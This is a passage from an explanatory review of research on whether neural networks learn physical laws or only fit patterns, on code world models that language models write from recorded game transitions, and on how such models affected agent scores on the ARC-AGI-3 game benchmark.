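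A neural ocean model did better on a milder test. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) gave it the simulated conditions of 6,000 years ago, which have different patterns from the training data but few values far outside its range. The model reproduced the large-scale patterns and seasonal changes but had trouble with the ocean's interior.

One possible remedy is to train neural models on physics-based simulations of warmer climates, so that they no longer have to extrapolate. But they would probably learn the simulator's mistakes too. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (Gan Zhang, 2026) found that neural models trained on a physics-based model with too many hot days also produced too many, while one trained on ERA5 matched the number in ERA5. The explicit model would then be doing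 the extrapolating, and the neural model could be only as reliable in a warmer climate as the simulations it learned from.

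## Do large neural networks learn the underlying law or only patterns that fit?

Researchers study this question in small simulated worlds whose rules they know exactly, because nobody can write down the complete law that, for example, a weather model should learn. Networks trained on varied data from such worlds often learn part of the rules, such as a street map or the position on a game board. But they still make mistakes in unfamiliar situations where applying the rules would easily give the right answer. Whether a network trained on planetary orbits learns Newton's law of gravity is more disputed, because the answer depends on the training and on how researchers look for the law.

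### Good orbits, wrong forces

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler accurately predicted the planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their orbits. Isaac Newton later found the law of force that explains the ellipses, which also applies to tides and falling objects. The orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues tests whether a network learns this law or only fits the orbits.

One study trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of planet positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in planet positions in new solar systems. But a network could predict orbits well by fitting ellipses, so accuracy alone couldn't show whether the transformer had learned the law of gravity.

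Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalizes from a few examples of a new task. (Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well.) The simplest version uses a walker on a line with five positions:

1. Train a network to predict the next step in random walks made up of "left", "right" and "stay".
2. Give each of the five positions a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 walks by where they end.
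3. Retrain a copy of the network briefly on those walks, then have it label new ones.
4. Do this 100 times with fresh random labels, and compare the results for pairs of new walks.

If the network has learned that only the position matters, it should always give the same label to two walks that end in the same place, and often give different labels to two that end in different places. Vafa and colleagues scored networks on both, from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). A transformer scored 0.48 for walks ending in the same place and 0.68 for walks ending in different places, even though the next step it rated most likely was always legal. An LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92.

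For the orbits, the labels were random weighted sums of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The retrained networks often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar states.

The researchers also retrained the network to output the strength of the gravitational force, then used PySR to find a formula for its outputs. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

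where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the star and r is the distance between them. PySR found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). The researchers then gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that predicts from the two most similar known cases. From that method's predictions, PySR recovered Newton's law all five times. The examples were therefore sufficient for a learner that already had the right variables.

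### One forced turn

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The training data did not include the map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network, trained on the shortest routes between pick-up and drop-off points, found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs. Another was trained on routes that wandered at random.

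Nearly all the turns the networks predicted were legal, but that is weak evidence that they had learned a map. In the paper's example, a program that picks columns at random on a Connect Four board with 1,000 rows would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore forced detours by replacing some of the network's turns with other legal ones chosen at random. The table shows how many rides still reached the destination by a valid route.

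| Chance of a forced turn at each step | Network trained on shortest routes | Network trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data average about 38 turns. If each turn has a 1% chance of being forced, roughly a third of rides would include a forced turn, and the share of valid rides fell by almost that much. This suggests one forced turn was usually enough to make the first network fail. A navigation program with an explicit street map would calculate a new route from wherever the detour led.

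Detours were less of a change for the network trained on random routes, because those routes already wandered a lot. But when the researchers drew the street map implied by that network's directions, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

### New speeds and new combinations

Video models have the harder task of learning from pixels. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained them on simulated videos of simple mechanics. In the easiest case, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed, and the law is

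next position = present position + speed × time

The models saw the first three frames, which are enough to work out the ball's speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the ball's speed in the generated frames. For speeds and sizes within the training range, the error fell from 0.022 to 0.012 as the model grew from 22 million to 310 million parameters and the training set from 30,000 to 3 million videos. The measuring method has an error of about 0.010, so an error of 0.012 is almost perfect.

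Outside the training range, the largest of these models had an error of 0.427, about 35 times its error inside the range. More data and larger models didn't reliably reduce this error. As the training data increased, the medium-sized model's error fell from 0.433 to 0.328, then rose to 0.358. Tests with collisions and falling balls gave the same overall result.

Scaling did help with new combinations. Each video in another set showed four of eight object types falling and colliding, which allows 70 combinations. People judged whether the generated videos looked physically plausible.

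| Combinations in training | Training videos | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |

Kang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the wider variety of combinations. But the number of videos rose at the same rate, so the table doesn't show the effect of variety separately from that of quantity. Model size also mattered, since 24% of the videos from a model about a fifth as large were implausible after it was trained on all 60 combinations.

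Some of the errors suggest that the models were copying the nearest training example. One model was trained only on fast balls, moving left and right. When given a slow ball moving right, it sometimes made the ball turn around, probably because a fast ball moving left was a close match. Another model was trained on red balls and blue squares. When given a blue ball, it turned the ball into a square, with no exceptions in 1,400 tests.

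The models did better when the missing cases lay between familiar ones. They handled collisions at new pairs of speeds if training examples surrounded those pairs. But when there was a wide gap in the training speeds, a ball that started at a speed in the gap tended to drift towards a speed the model had seen.

These models were small and trained only on toy videos, so much larger ones might behave differently. But the 2026 survey *World Models* draws a similar conclusion about current video generators. Objects in their videos generally fall and collide as they should, but nothing in the models enforces the laws of physics.

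An explicit rule for the ball's motion would work at any speed, but it needs the ball's position as an input. Kang and colleagues measured the position by averaging the coordinates of the coloured pixels, a hand-designed method that failed on the more complicated scenes.

### A board inside the network

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) used probes to test whether its internal activations encode the state of the board. A probe is a small separate model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations without changing the network.

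A nonlinear probe read the board accurately, but a linear one, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did poorly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then found that linear probes work well if they label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead of "black", "white" or "empty". The earlier linear probe failed because it labeled squares by color, while the network encodes the board relative to whoever is about to move.

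A successful probe shows that a network contains information, but not that the network uses it. To test for use, the 2023 researchers edited the activations to change a square on the internal board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that later work found linear board representations even in single-layer transformers. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports evidence for an internal board in seven kinds of language model.

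When Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe to Othello, a trained transformer did no better than an untrained one. Its retrained copies tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves. But in the same study, pre-training raised a transformer's accuracy at identifying which colour had more pieces from 75% to 96%. The network had evidently learned something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect.

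Training data also made a large difference in the 2024 study. A network trained on random Othello games still played almost entirely legal moves when some moves were forced on it, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### The taxi network had a map after all

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) examined the taxi network trained on random routes and found a good map inside it. For 99.6% of intersections, probes of the network's activations could detect when the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. In 89% of cases, probes also identified which intersection a given turn would lead to.

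The network uses this map. The researchers edited its activations to move the taxi to a different intersection one turn from the destination. The network then chose the correct turn from the new location in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to errors in how the network represents the taxi's location. The internal codes for thousands of intersections overlap, so the signal for a wrong intersection can overwhelm a weak signal for the right one. This happens especially when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map.

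Strengthening the correct signal raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate on a severe detour test from 63% to 72%. This supports the explanation, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed. A correct map is of limited help to someone relying on the predictions if the network can't use it reliably.

The original conclusion still looks right for the network trained on shortest routes, where only 13% of intersections met the same 90% standard.

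A better internal map may not improve behavior much either. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) proposed training a transformer to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. When Beckmann and colleagues applied this method to a smaller taxi network, the share of street connections they could read from the network rose from 82% to 95%, but success on the detour test rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

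### Looking for Newton's law again

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the orbit study damaged what it was meant to measure, because the inductive bias probe retrains the whole network and can overwrite what the network had learned. They repeated the experiment with a linear probe that left the network unchanged, and tested it on 50 sets of orbits outside the training distribution. The probe's force predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.45 when the same probe was applied to the raw positions and 0.05 with full retraining.

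They blame the retraining data, in which every star had the same mass. The retrained network lost much of its information about speed and distance. This plausibly explains the poor force predictions in our solar system. It is a less convincing explanation for the five strange formulas, because Vafa and colleagues obtained those after retraining on about 9,000 systems with stars of different masses.

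Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, where the original network predicted poorly, the linear probe's average error was 140%, but retraining reduced it to 18%, apparently because the network learned the task from the new examples.

Even so, the linear probe fell well short of recovering Newton's law. Its average error on the force was 24.5%, and the formula that symbolic regression extracted from it contained 1/r² plus an unexplained remainder. Also, the fact that a probe can read the force from the network doesn't show that the network uses it to predict orbits. Editing the force signal, as researchers did with the Othello board and the taxi's position, would test that.

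In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and started with no information about which tokens were neighbours. It learned the layout of space only roughly, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone an inverse-square law. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

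Two are enough for Newton's method. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × present position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

and the acceleration comes from gravity. With only two positions, a linear probe could read the force almost perfectly (R² of 0.999). With 100 positions, the force was less clear (about 0.9), but the size and shape of the ellipse were almost perfectly readable (0.998). A transformer can thus learn either Kepler's description or Newton's, depending on how much of the past it sees.

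The network that fitted ellipses predicted orbits more accurately, because using many past positions makes it less sensitive to noise. Ordinary training therefore does little to steer a network toward the force law. Liu and colleagues speculate that the Newtonian network would do better in radically new situations, but they didn't test this.

Their version of the problem was also easier, since every star pulled equally strongly. If the stars' masses vary, as in the original study, two positions don't reveal how strong the pull is. Someone also had to know in advance that the recent past was enough. Knowing that is much weaker than knowing the law of gravity, but it is still human knowledge about the form of the answer.

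### Predicting and writing the law down

The networks in all these experiments output the next position, turn or frame directly. A language model can also write a rule or program and run it.

Vafa and colleagues gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them. They asked the models to predict the rest of the force values without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could almost certainly have stated Newton's law if asked, so a model can know a law without recognising where it applies.

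*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test in which a language model reads 12 observations from an invented world and must state the world's rules. In that world, force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push produces a steady speed. The model must use as few rules as possible and avoid words such as "acceleration" and "momentum". Giving the model the rule and asking for predictions would measure a different capability, according to the paper.

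If a language model writes the correct law of gravity as a program, the program can simulate an orbit of any size, whether or not the model's own activations encode that law. So a network that extrapolates badly by itself could still produce an explicit model that extrapolates well. But the network also has to generate the right rule, and a familiar rule that fits the observations so far may be wrong.

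## Do world models written as programs carry over to new levels and rules?

Programs usually carry over to new levels that rearrange familiar objects, because a rule written for doors in general also applies to doors in new places. New rules are harder, because the agent has to rewrite part of the program. In both cases the program must contain the right rule, and a program with a wrong rule can still reproduce everything the agent has seen.

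A code world model is a program that predicts the next state, and today a language model usually writes it. Writing the rules as code can make the same language model's predictions far more reliable. In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model the written rules of three simulated worlds. All 24 test runs of 20 steps were exactly right when the model turned the rules into programs, but none were when it predicted each next state directly. A correct program makes no errors that could accumulate, whereas even a predictor that is right 90% of the time at each step would get through 20 steps without an error in only 12% of runs.

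People supplied the rules in that test. An agent in an unfamiliar place has to work them out from experience.

### From recorded moves to a plan

The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent tries some actions and records each transition: the state before, the action and the state after.
2. A language model reads a sample of the transitions and writes a function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
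3. The computer runs this function on every recorded transition and compares the results with what happened. This is replay verification.
4. The language model receives the mismatches and repairs the function, and the computer checks it again.
5. Once the function reproduces the record, a planner runs it forward under many sequences of actions and picks a good one. The agent acts, and any wrong prediction goes back to step 4.

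*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) introduced this procedure in roughly its present form. Earlier systems had learned world models in small, purpose-built programming languages, while WorldCoder had GPT-4 write them in Python. It represents each state as a list of objects with names, positions and properties, such as whether a door is locked.

One of the tests was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. WorldCoder built its model from the first 50 actions, and that model also worked on levels with more boxes. Neural agents that learn by trial and error needed over a million steps to learn two-box levels. WorldCoder couldn't solve levels with five or more boxes, but Tang and colleagues blame the planner, since finding a solution takes a long search even with perfect rules.

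GPT-4's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Sokoban. But an agent that used a language model to choose each move solved only 15% of the basic levels, so knowledge of the game wasn't enough to play it well. WorldCoder also learned the rule for an added pair of teleport gates, which stop working when a box blocks them. This is fairly good evidence that the method can learn a new rule, although the rest of the game was well known.

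WorldCoder has one more requirement, which is that the program must imply that the agent can reach its goal. If the goal is to open a door with a key and the agent has never earned a reward, the program might guess that touching the key earns one. The guess may be wrong, but it sends the agent to the key. Tang and colleagues prove that the agent then reaches its goal within

D × (K + 1) actions

where D is the greatest distance between any two states, in actions, and K is the largest number of independent observations needed to rule out wrong programs. Each failed plan takes at most D actions and rules something out. If D is 20 and K is 5, the agent needs at most 120 actions. The proof assumes a world without randomness, a perfect planner and a language model that always finds a program meeting both requirements.

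### Three rules that fit the same record

Suppose a game has coloured keys and doors, and the agent has tried four combinations. The red key opened the red door and the blue key opened the blue door, but neither key opened the other door. At least three rules fit this record:

| Rule for opening the door | Recorded cases right | Green key, green door | Green key, red door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door have the same colour | 4 of 4 | Opens (right) | Stays shut (right) |
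| Both are red or both are blue | 4 of 4 | Stays shut (wrong) | Stays shut (right) |
| Any pair except red with blue | 4 of 4 | Opens (right) | Opens (wrong) |

The same-colour rule works for colours the agent has never seen. The rule that lists red and blue predicts that every door of a new colour will stay shut, even with the right key. All three rules pass replay verification, so the agent would have to try the green key on both doors to tell them apart.

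A language model would probably write the same-colour rule, because its training data describes many games in which keys work that way. That rule is also the shortest to describe here. But if this game's designer had made only red and blue keys work, a preference for familiar or short rules would produce the wrong program.

An ordinary network might have a separate input for each colour. Its weights for green would then be untrained, so it could get green wrong. With an input for "same colour", the network could handle green as well. The program has an advantage because Python has a built-in equality test.

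*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a similar rule for a video game, in which a key's shape must match the shape its door requires. Its system writes such a rule once, for any key and any door. After a program passes replay verification, a separate AI critic checks it for details specific to a single level. The critic would probably flag the rule that lists red and blue. The system also rejects any program that reads the file of recorded transitions, since such a program could pass verification by looking up the answers.

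### Learning from the same data

In Schwoebel and colleagues' best-known result, programs predicted 100% of test cases correctly when the numbers were ten times larger than usual, while a small neural network got 0%. But the language model that wrote the programs was given the written rules, while the network had only examples, so the result doesn't compare how well the two learn.

They also ran a fairer test, in which the language model had to write its program from the same 1,000 transitions as the network. The simulated world is a software team with a backlog of work, bugs and debt (shortcuts that someone will have to fix later). Under one rule, the team gains one bug for every four units of debt, rounded down.

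| Model | Information | Exactly right, usual range | Exactly right, ten times the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Written rules | 100% | 100% |
| Program | 1,000 transitions | 43% | 43% |
| Small neural network | 1,000 transitions | 40% | 0% |
| Copy of the nearest recorded case | 1,000 transitions | 17% | 0% |

The program was wrong more than half the time, but it was no worse on the larger numbers. This supports the idea that programs extrapolate better than networks from the same data, although the language model also had the benefit of its own training. A single wrong number made the whole prediction count as wrong, so the network could have scored 0% even if its predictions were nearly right. Quome, the company behind the software used in the study, also led the study.

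The program's main mistake was in the rule for computing bugs from debt. The transitions came from random actions, which rarely let debt build up. If the recorded debt never exceeds 3, dividing it by 4, 5 or 6 and rounding down always gives zero bugs, so all three rules fit the data equally well. At a debt of 40, they predict 10, 8 and 6 bugs.

Using a larger language model didn't help. The program written by a 30-billion-parameter model reproduced about 90% of the recorded transitions but got only 33% of the test cases right. All the models tested were small, and a stronger one might do better, but its program would still be a guess about transitions that weren't recorded.

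Better-chosen actions did help. In another test, Schwoebel and colleagues gave an agent a list of 108 possible rules and had it choose actions that would rule out as many as possible. It found the right rule after 11.2 transitions on average, versus 14.7 with random actions. In two of the five cases, the agent never found the right rule within the step limit when it acted randomly. An agent that must think of the rules itself has a harder task, because its list may not include the right one.

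### Many small programs

Language models are worse at writing one large program than several small ones. When Schwoebel and colleagues had their small language model write worlds as programs from written rules, its accuracy fell from 100% with 4 interacting rules to 53% with 8 and 15% with 16.

PoE-World, by Piriyakulkij and colleagues, therefore combines hundreds of small programs. One might make the player move left when the action is "left", and another might make the player die on touching a skull. Each program's output becomes a probability distribution with a peak at the value it predicts, or a flat one if it predicts nothing. The combined prediction is

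p(next state) ∝ p₁(next state)^θ₁ × p₂(next state)^θ₂ × …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the programs' predictions and θ₁, θ₂ and so on are their weights. An optimiser chooses the weights that make the recorded transitions most probable, and the system deletes programs with very low weights.

For example, suppose a player standing against a wall presses "left", and the possible speeds are −2, 0 and 2. The program for moving left gives these speeds probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 and has weight 1. A program for walls gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05 and has weight 2. The product for a speed of 0 is 0.05 × 0.9² = 0.0405, and the products for −2 and 2 are 0.00225 and 0.000125. Dividing 0.0405 by the sum of all three products gives a 94% chance that the player stays still.

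The PoE-World paper tested its agent on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and on altered versions that rearranged the same kinds of object. The agent had no demonstration of the altered versions and at most 3,000 steps of practice. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponents', so it ranges from −21 to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a score of 100 means the player collected a key.

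| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural agent, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Neural agent, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World scored about the same in Pong and in the altered version, but lost badly in both. The neural agent apparently practised each version separately, so its scores reflect how much practice it needs, not how well it transfers. It also had no world model, so the table is evidence that programs help an agent learn quickly, but not that they are better than neural world models. The nearest evidence that they are is a remark by Piriyakulkij and colleagues that Diamond, a neural world model, still predicts players walking through walls after training on almost 100 hours of play.

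PoE-World was also less reliable in Montezuma's Revenge than its scores suggest. Planning succeeded in 5 of 9 attempts on the original level and 4 of 9 on the altered one. The model predicted the whole next state correctly for 31% of randomly chosen frames on the original level and 43% on the altered one.

Part of the success came from rules that exclude physically impossible states. Without them, planning succeeded in only 2 of 9 attempts on each level, although single-step prediction accuracy hardly changed. That accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how useful a world model is for planning.

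WorldCoder modeled Montezuma's Revenge with a single program of fewer than 100 lines, which let the player fly around the level. Both systems write Python, so the difference probably comes largely from splitting the model into parts. Piriyakulkij and colleagues point out that neural networks can have separate parts too.

### One life in a random world

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, which also combines small programs but learns them from a single episode without goals or rewards. It learns in a version of Crafter, a survival game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight zombies that move partly at random. A language model explores the game using only general knowledge of such games.

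Each program, or law, has a condition and an effect. A law about zombies applies only when a zombie is present, and it predicts only the zombie's movement. For each transition, OneLife adjusts only the weights of the laws that made a prediction about it.

Khan and colleagues tested the model on 23 scenarios covering the game's main rules. For each transition, the model had to rank the true next state against 6 to 10 impossible ones, such as one where the player makes a pickaxe without the materials. In 16 of the 23 scenarios, it ranked the true state higher on average than its main rival did.

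| Method | True state ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% |
| WorldCoder | 0% |
| OneLife's laws, weights fitted as in PoE-World | 10.8% |
| OneLife's laws, no fitting of weights | 13.0% |
| OneLife | 18.7% |

The main baseline combined OneLife's own laws with PoE-World's method of fitting weights, because the rest of PoE-World was specific to Atari. The result is therefore evidence that OneLife weights programs better. It doesn't show that programs work better than neural networks, because the comparison included no neural world model. Even OneLife usually ranked an impossible state first.

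The model may still be good enough to choose between very different plans. In three scenarios, it correctly predicted which of two plans would work better, such as making a sword before fighting zombies rather than fighting at once, though random guessing would get all three right one time in eight.

### When the rules change

WorldCoder can reuse an old program as the starting point for a new one. When Tang and colleagues moved it from an empty room to one with a key and a locked door, it needed some new experience to learn how these objects work. When only the instruction changed, to "open the door", it needed no more experience, because its program for the world was still right and only the part that defined success had to change. A network trained to choose actions directly doesn't separate how the world works from what counts as success, although a neural world model can.

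Courtis and colleagues measured how much effort it took to update a world model written as a program when the rules of one demanding video game changed. They compared several ways of organising the code when an existing object behaved differently, when a rule that applied everywhere changed, and when later levels introduced new objects.

Updating the code after a change to one object took the least work when the code separated rules by object type where the evidence supported it, but kept rules that affected several objects together. Requiring every rule to belong to a single object type made predictions worse, because many events involve several objects. In the later levels, the language model usually had to make large changes however it had organised the code. The old rules may still hold on a new level, but they don't cover the objects or behaviour that the level introduces.

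Courtis and colleagues also compared OPINE-World with WorldCoder on simple grid games, using the same language model for both. In the first episode of a game with a key and a door, OPINE-World took 1.06 times as many actions as the best solution, and WorldCoder took 2.45 times as many. On a harder version that also required picking up an object, WorldCoder's planner found no solution in 24 hours. OPINE-World writes its own planner for each game, which can include shortcuts for the search. However, WorldCoder mastered the two-box version of Sokoban in fewer episodes.

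### Programs and networks together

Rules are harder to write for worlds described in ordinary language. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, combined Python rules with a neural language model in three such worlds: school science experiments, an online shop and crafting in Minecraft. The network gives each possible next state a probability, and each rule adds or subtracts points. The combined score is

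score = network's probability × e^(γE)

where E is the total from the rules. The researchers set γ to 1 plus the largest gap between the logarithms of the network's probabilities. If the rules favour one state over another by a full point, that state therefore scores higher however strongly the network disagrees.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the next state, for networks with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. The network in the combination trained on 35–60% of the data, mostly cases that the rules didn't cover.

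| World and network | Network in the combination, alone | Rules alone | Combination | Network trained on all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, 1 billion | 61.7 | 54.7 | 68.3 | 64.4 |
| Science, 4 billion | 68.5 | 58.4 | 71.0 | 68.3 |
| Shop, 1 billion | 45.9 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 47.5 |
| Shop, 4 billion | 46.1 | 90.8 | 92.6 | 47.3 |
| Crafting, 1 billion | 75.4 | 81.2 | 87.7 | 80.5 |
| Crafting, 4 billion | 85.1 | 77.0 | 88.4 | 90.1 |

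The rules did far better than the networks in the shop, where pages follow a fixed structure, but worse on science, which takes more everyday knowledge. The combination beat either one alone every time, but in crafting the larger network did best when it trained on all the data.

The networks were small, and a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the rules. GPT-5-mini alone scored 81.4% in the shop, so the low neural scores there don't show that networks can't learn such a world. The test questions also came from the same three worlds as the training data, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their rules are specific to each world. The results suggest that rules and networks make different mistakes, but they don't show that the combination carries over to new worlds.

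### Finding the objects, the noise and the hidden state

Most of these systems start with a list of objects that people or other software prepared. Khan and colleagues had to rebuild Crafter so that every object and property was available as text. OPINE-World, which was built for the unfamiliar games without instructions in ARC-AGI-3, can start from pixels. It writes a second program that turns each picture into objects.

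It also looks for properties that its list of objects lacks. Suppose the agent has tried to move right ten times, and it moved six times and stayed still four times. OPINE-World measures the uncertainty about an action as

1 − (number of times the commonest result occurred) ÷ (number of attempts + 1)

which is 1 − 6/11, or about 0.45. If the system then separates the cases with a wall on the right, the agent moved in all six open cases and stayed still in all four blocked ones. The uncertainty falls to 0.14 and 0.20, so the wall was probably the missing property. In nine games where this component affected how far the agent got, the agent discovered 920 different effects with it and 449 without it.

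This reasoning assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. If movement were partly random, the system would search for a cause that doesn't exist. WorldCoder makes the same assumption, and its program must match every recorded transition exactly. The program could match a random event only by adding a special case for it, which would be useless on a new level. PoE-World and OneLife avoid this problem by predicting probabilities.

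Hidden information is another difficulty. OneLife assumes that the agent can see everything that affects the next state. PoE-World's programs can also read the history, so they can compute, for example, how long a player has been falling. OPINE-World keeps a history too, but this helps only if the agent's past observations are enough to determine the hidden fact.

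## What did writing the world model as code gain and cost agents on ARC-AGI-3?

The most direct measurements of how a code world model affects an agent's performance come from ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that Courtis and colleagues built OPINE-World to play. On its public games, requiring agents to write a program lowered their scores more often than it raised them. Agents that also had to simplify the program and verify it by replay scored 2 to 13 points higher than agents using a plain written description of the rules, but used roughly two to three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for). By November 2026, the strongest models scored close to 100 with or without a program, and writing one only saved them a few moves, sometimes at several times the price. Nobody seems to have published the same comparison on games that developers can't practise on.

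### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. Each game shows the agent a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the agent can move in four directions, click on a cell, undo or reset. The agent is not told the rules, the goal or what the actions do. Each game has several levels, and later levels usually add something new while keeping the old rules.

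The games contain no randomness, which suits programs, but the grid doesn't always show the whole state. A hidden counter or an object off the screen can affect what happens next.

For each level the agent finishes,

level score = 100 × (human actions ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 115

where "human actions" is the median number among the people who finished that level in ARC Prize's tests. If people typically need 40 actions, an agent that takes 50 scores 64 and an agent that takes 80 scores 25. Later levels count for more in a game's score, which can't exceed 100.

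Only actions in the real game count toward the score. An agent can try thousands of moves in its own program without losing points, so a good world model improves the score however much computation it took to build.

### The hidden games fell without a program

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games, with 183 levels, and keeps others hidden. Developers can practise on the public games, and newer models may have seen them during training, so the hidden games are a better test of whether an agent can handle something new. The hidden games include a "semi-private" set of 55, on which ARC Prize runs the tests itself.

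The table gives scores on that set. Most come from *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest ones from ARC Prize's December results.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
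| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

A harness is the software around an AI model that gives it memory, tools and prompts. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. These two settings had already tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

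Neither setting involves writing a program. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a separate test in which the model could run code in a sandbox, so the model apparently got the 99.9% by working out the games in its own reasoning. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. It did write down rules, positions and plans in its own shorthand, which people can read with some effort but a computer can't run. For example, it wrote one step of a plan as "retract10 to2".

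The gap between the two columns is a kind of capability loss. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only text that people can see. Letting it also keep its hidden reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at the same reasoning effort. But the notes didn't have to be a complete world model, and the adapter also handles long conversations differently, so the gap doesn't show how much capability such a requirement would take away.

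### Four versions of one agent

The best evidence on this question comes from *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026). Rodionov had earlier built an agent that combined a code world model with simplification and replay verification. The new study added these parts one at a time and tested each version on the 25 public games. All four versions ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could use files and run Python.

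1. In the text version, the agent keeps a written description of the game's rules. It can write throwaway scripts but doesn't have to maintain a simulator.
2. In the program version, it must also maintain a program that simulates the game and another that plans. It can organise them however it likes.
3. The simplification version adds regular prompts to replace special cases with general rules. The agent gets one such prompt at a time early in the game and four at a time later.
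4. The verification version also fixes the program's structure. One part computes the next state, and others reconstruct the start of a level, draw the screen and plan. The agent gets templates and ready-made checking programs, with instructions to run the checks after every change to its model.

The main checking program replays every recorded attempt through the agent's program. After each action, the agent's program must reproduce all 4,096 cells of the screen, except when the attempt ends. It must also correctly predict whether the level is over. In another check, the agent's planner must solve the completed levels inside the agent's program. The harness didn't enforce any of this, so the agent could skip the checks or make a move that its program hadn't predicted.

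As with the coloured keys and doors, a program can match the whole record and still be wrong. Lehmann and colleagues give the example of a public game in which a bar of 64 cells shows how many moves the player has left. If the player starts with M moves, then after n moves

lit cells = 64 × (M − n) ÷ M, rounded to a whole number

After one move the bar shows 63 cells, which fits any M from 43 to 127. After two moves it shows 61, which narrows M to the range from 43 to 51. Nine versions of the program, one for each possible M, would then pass replay verification, but they would make different predictions about when the player runs out of moves.

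A written description of the rules is also an explicit world model, so Rodionov's study measures what code adds over a text description. Every agent in the study had a written model.

### What each addition was worth

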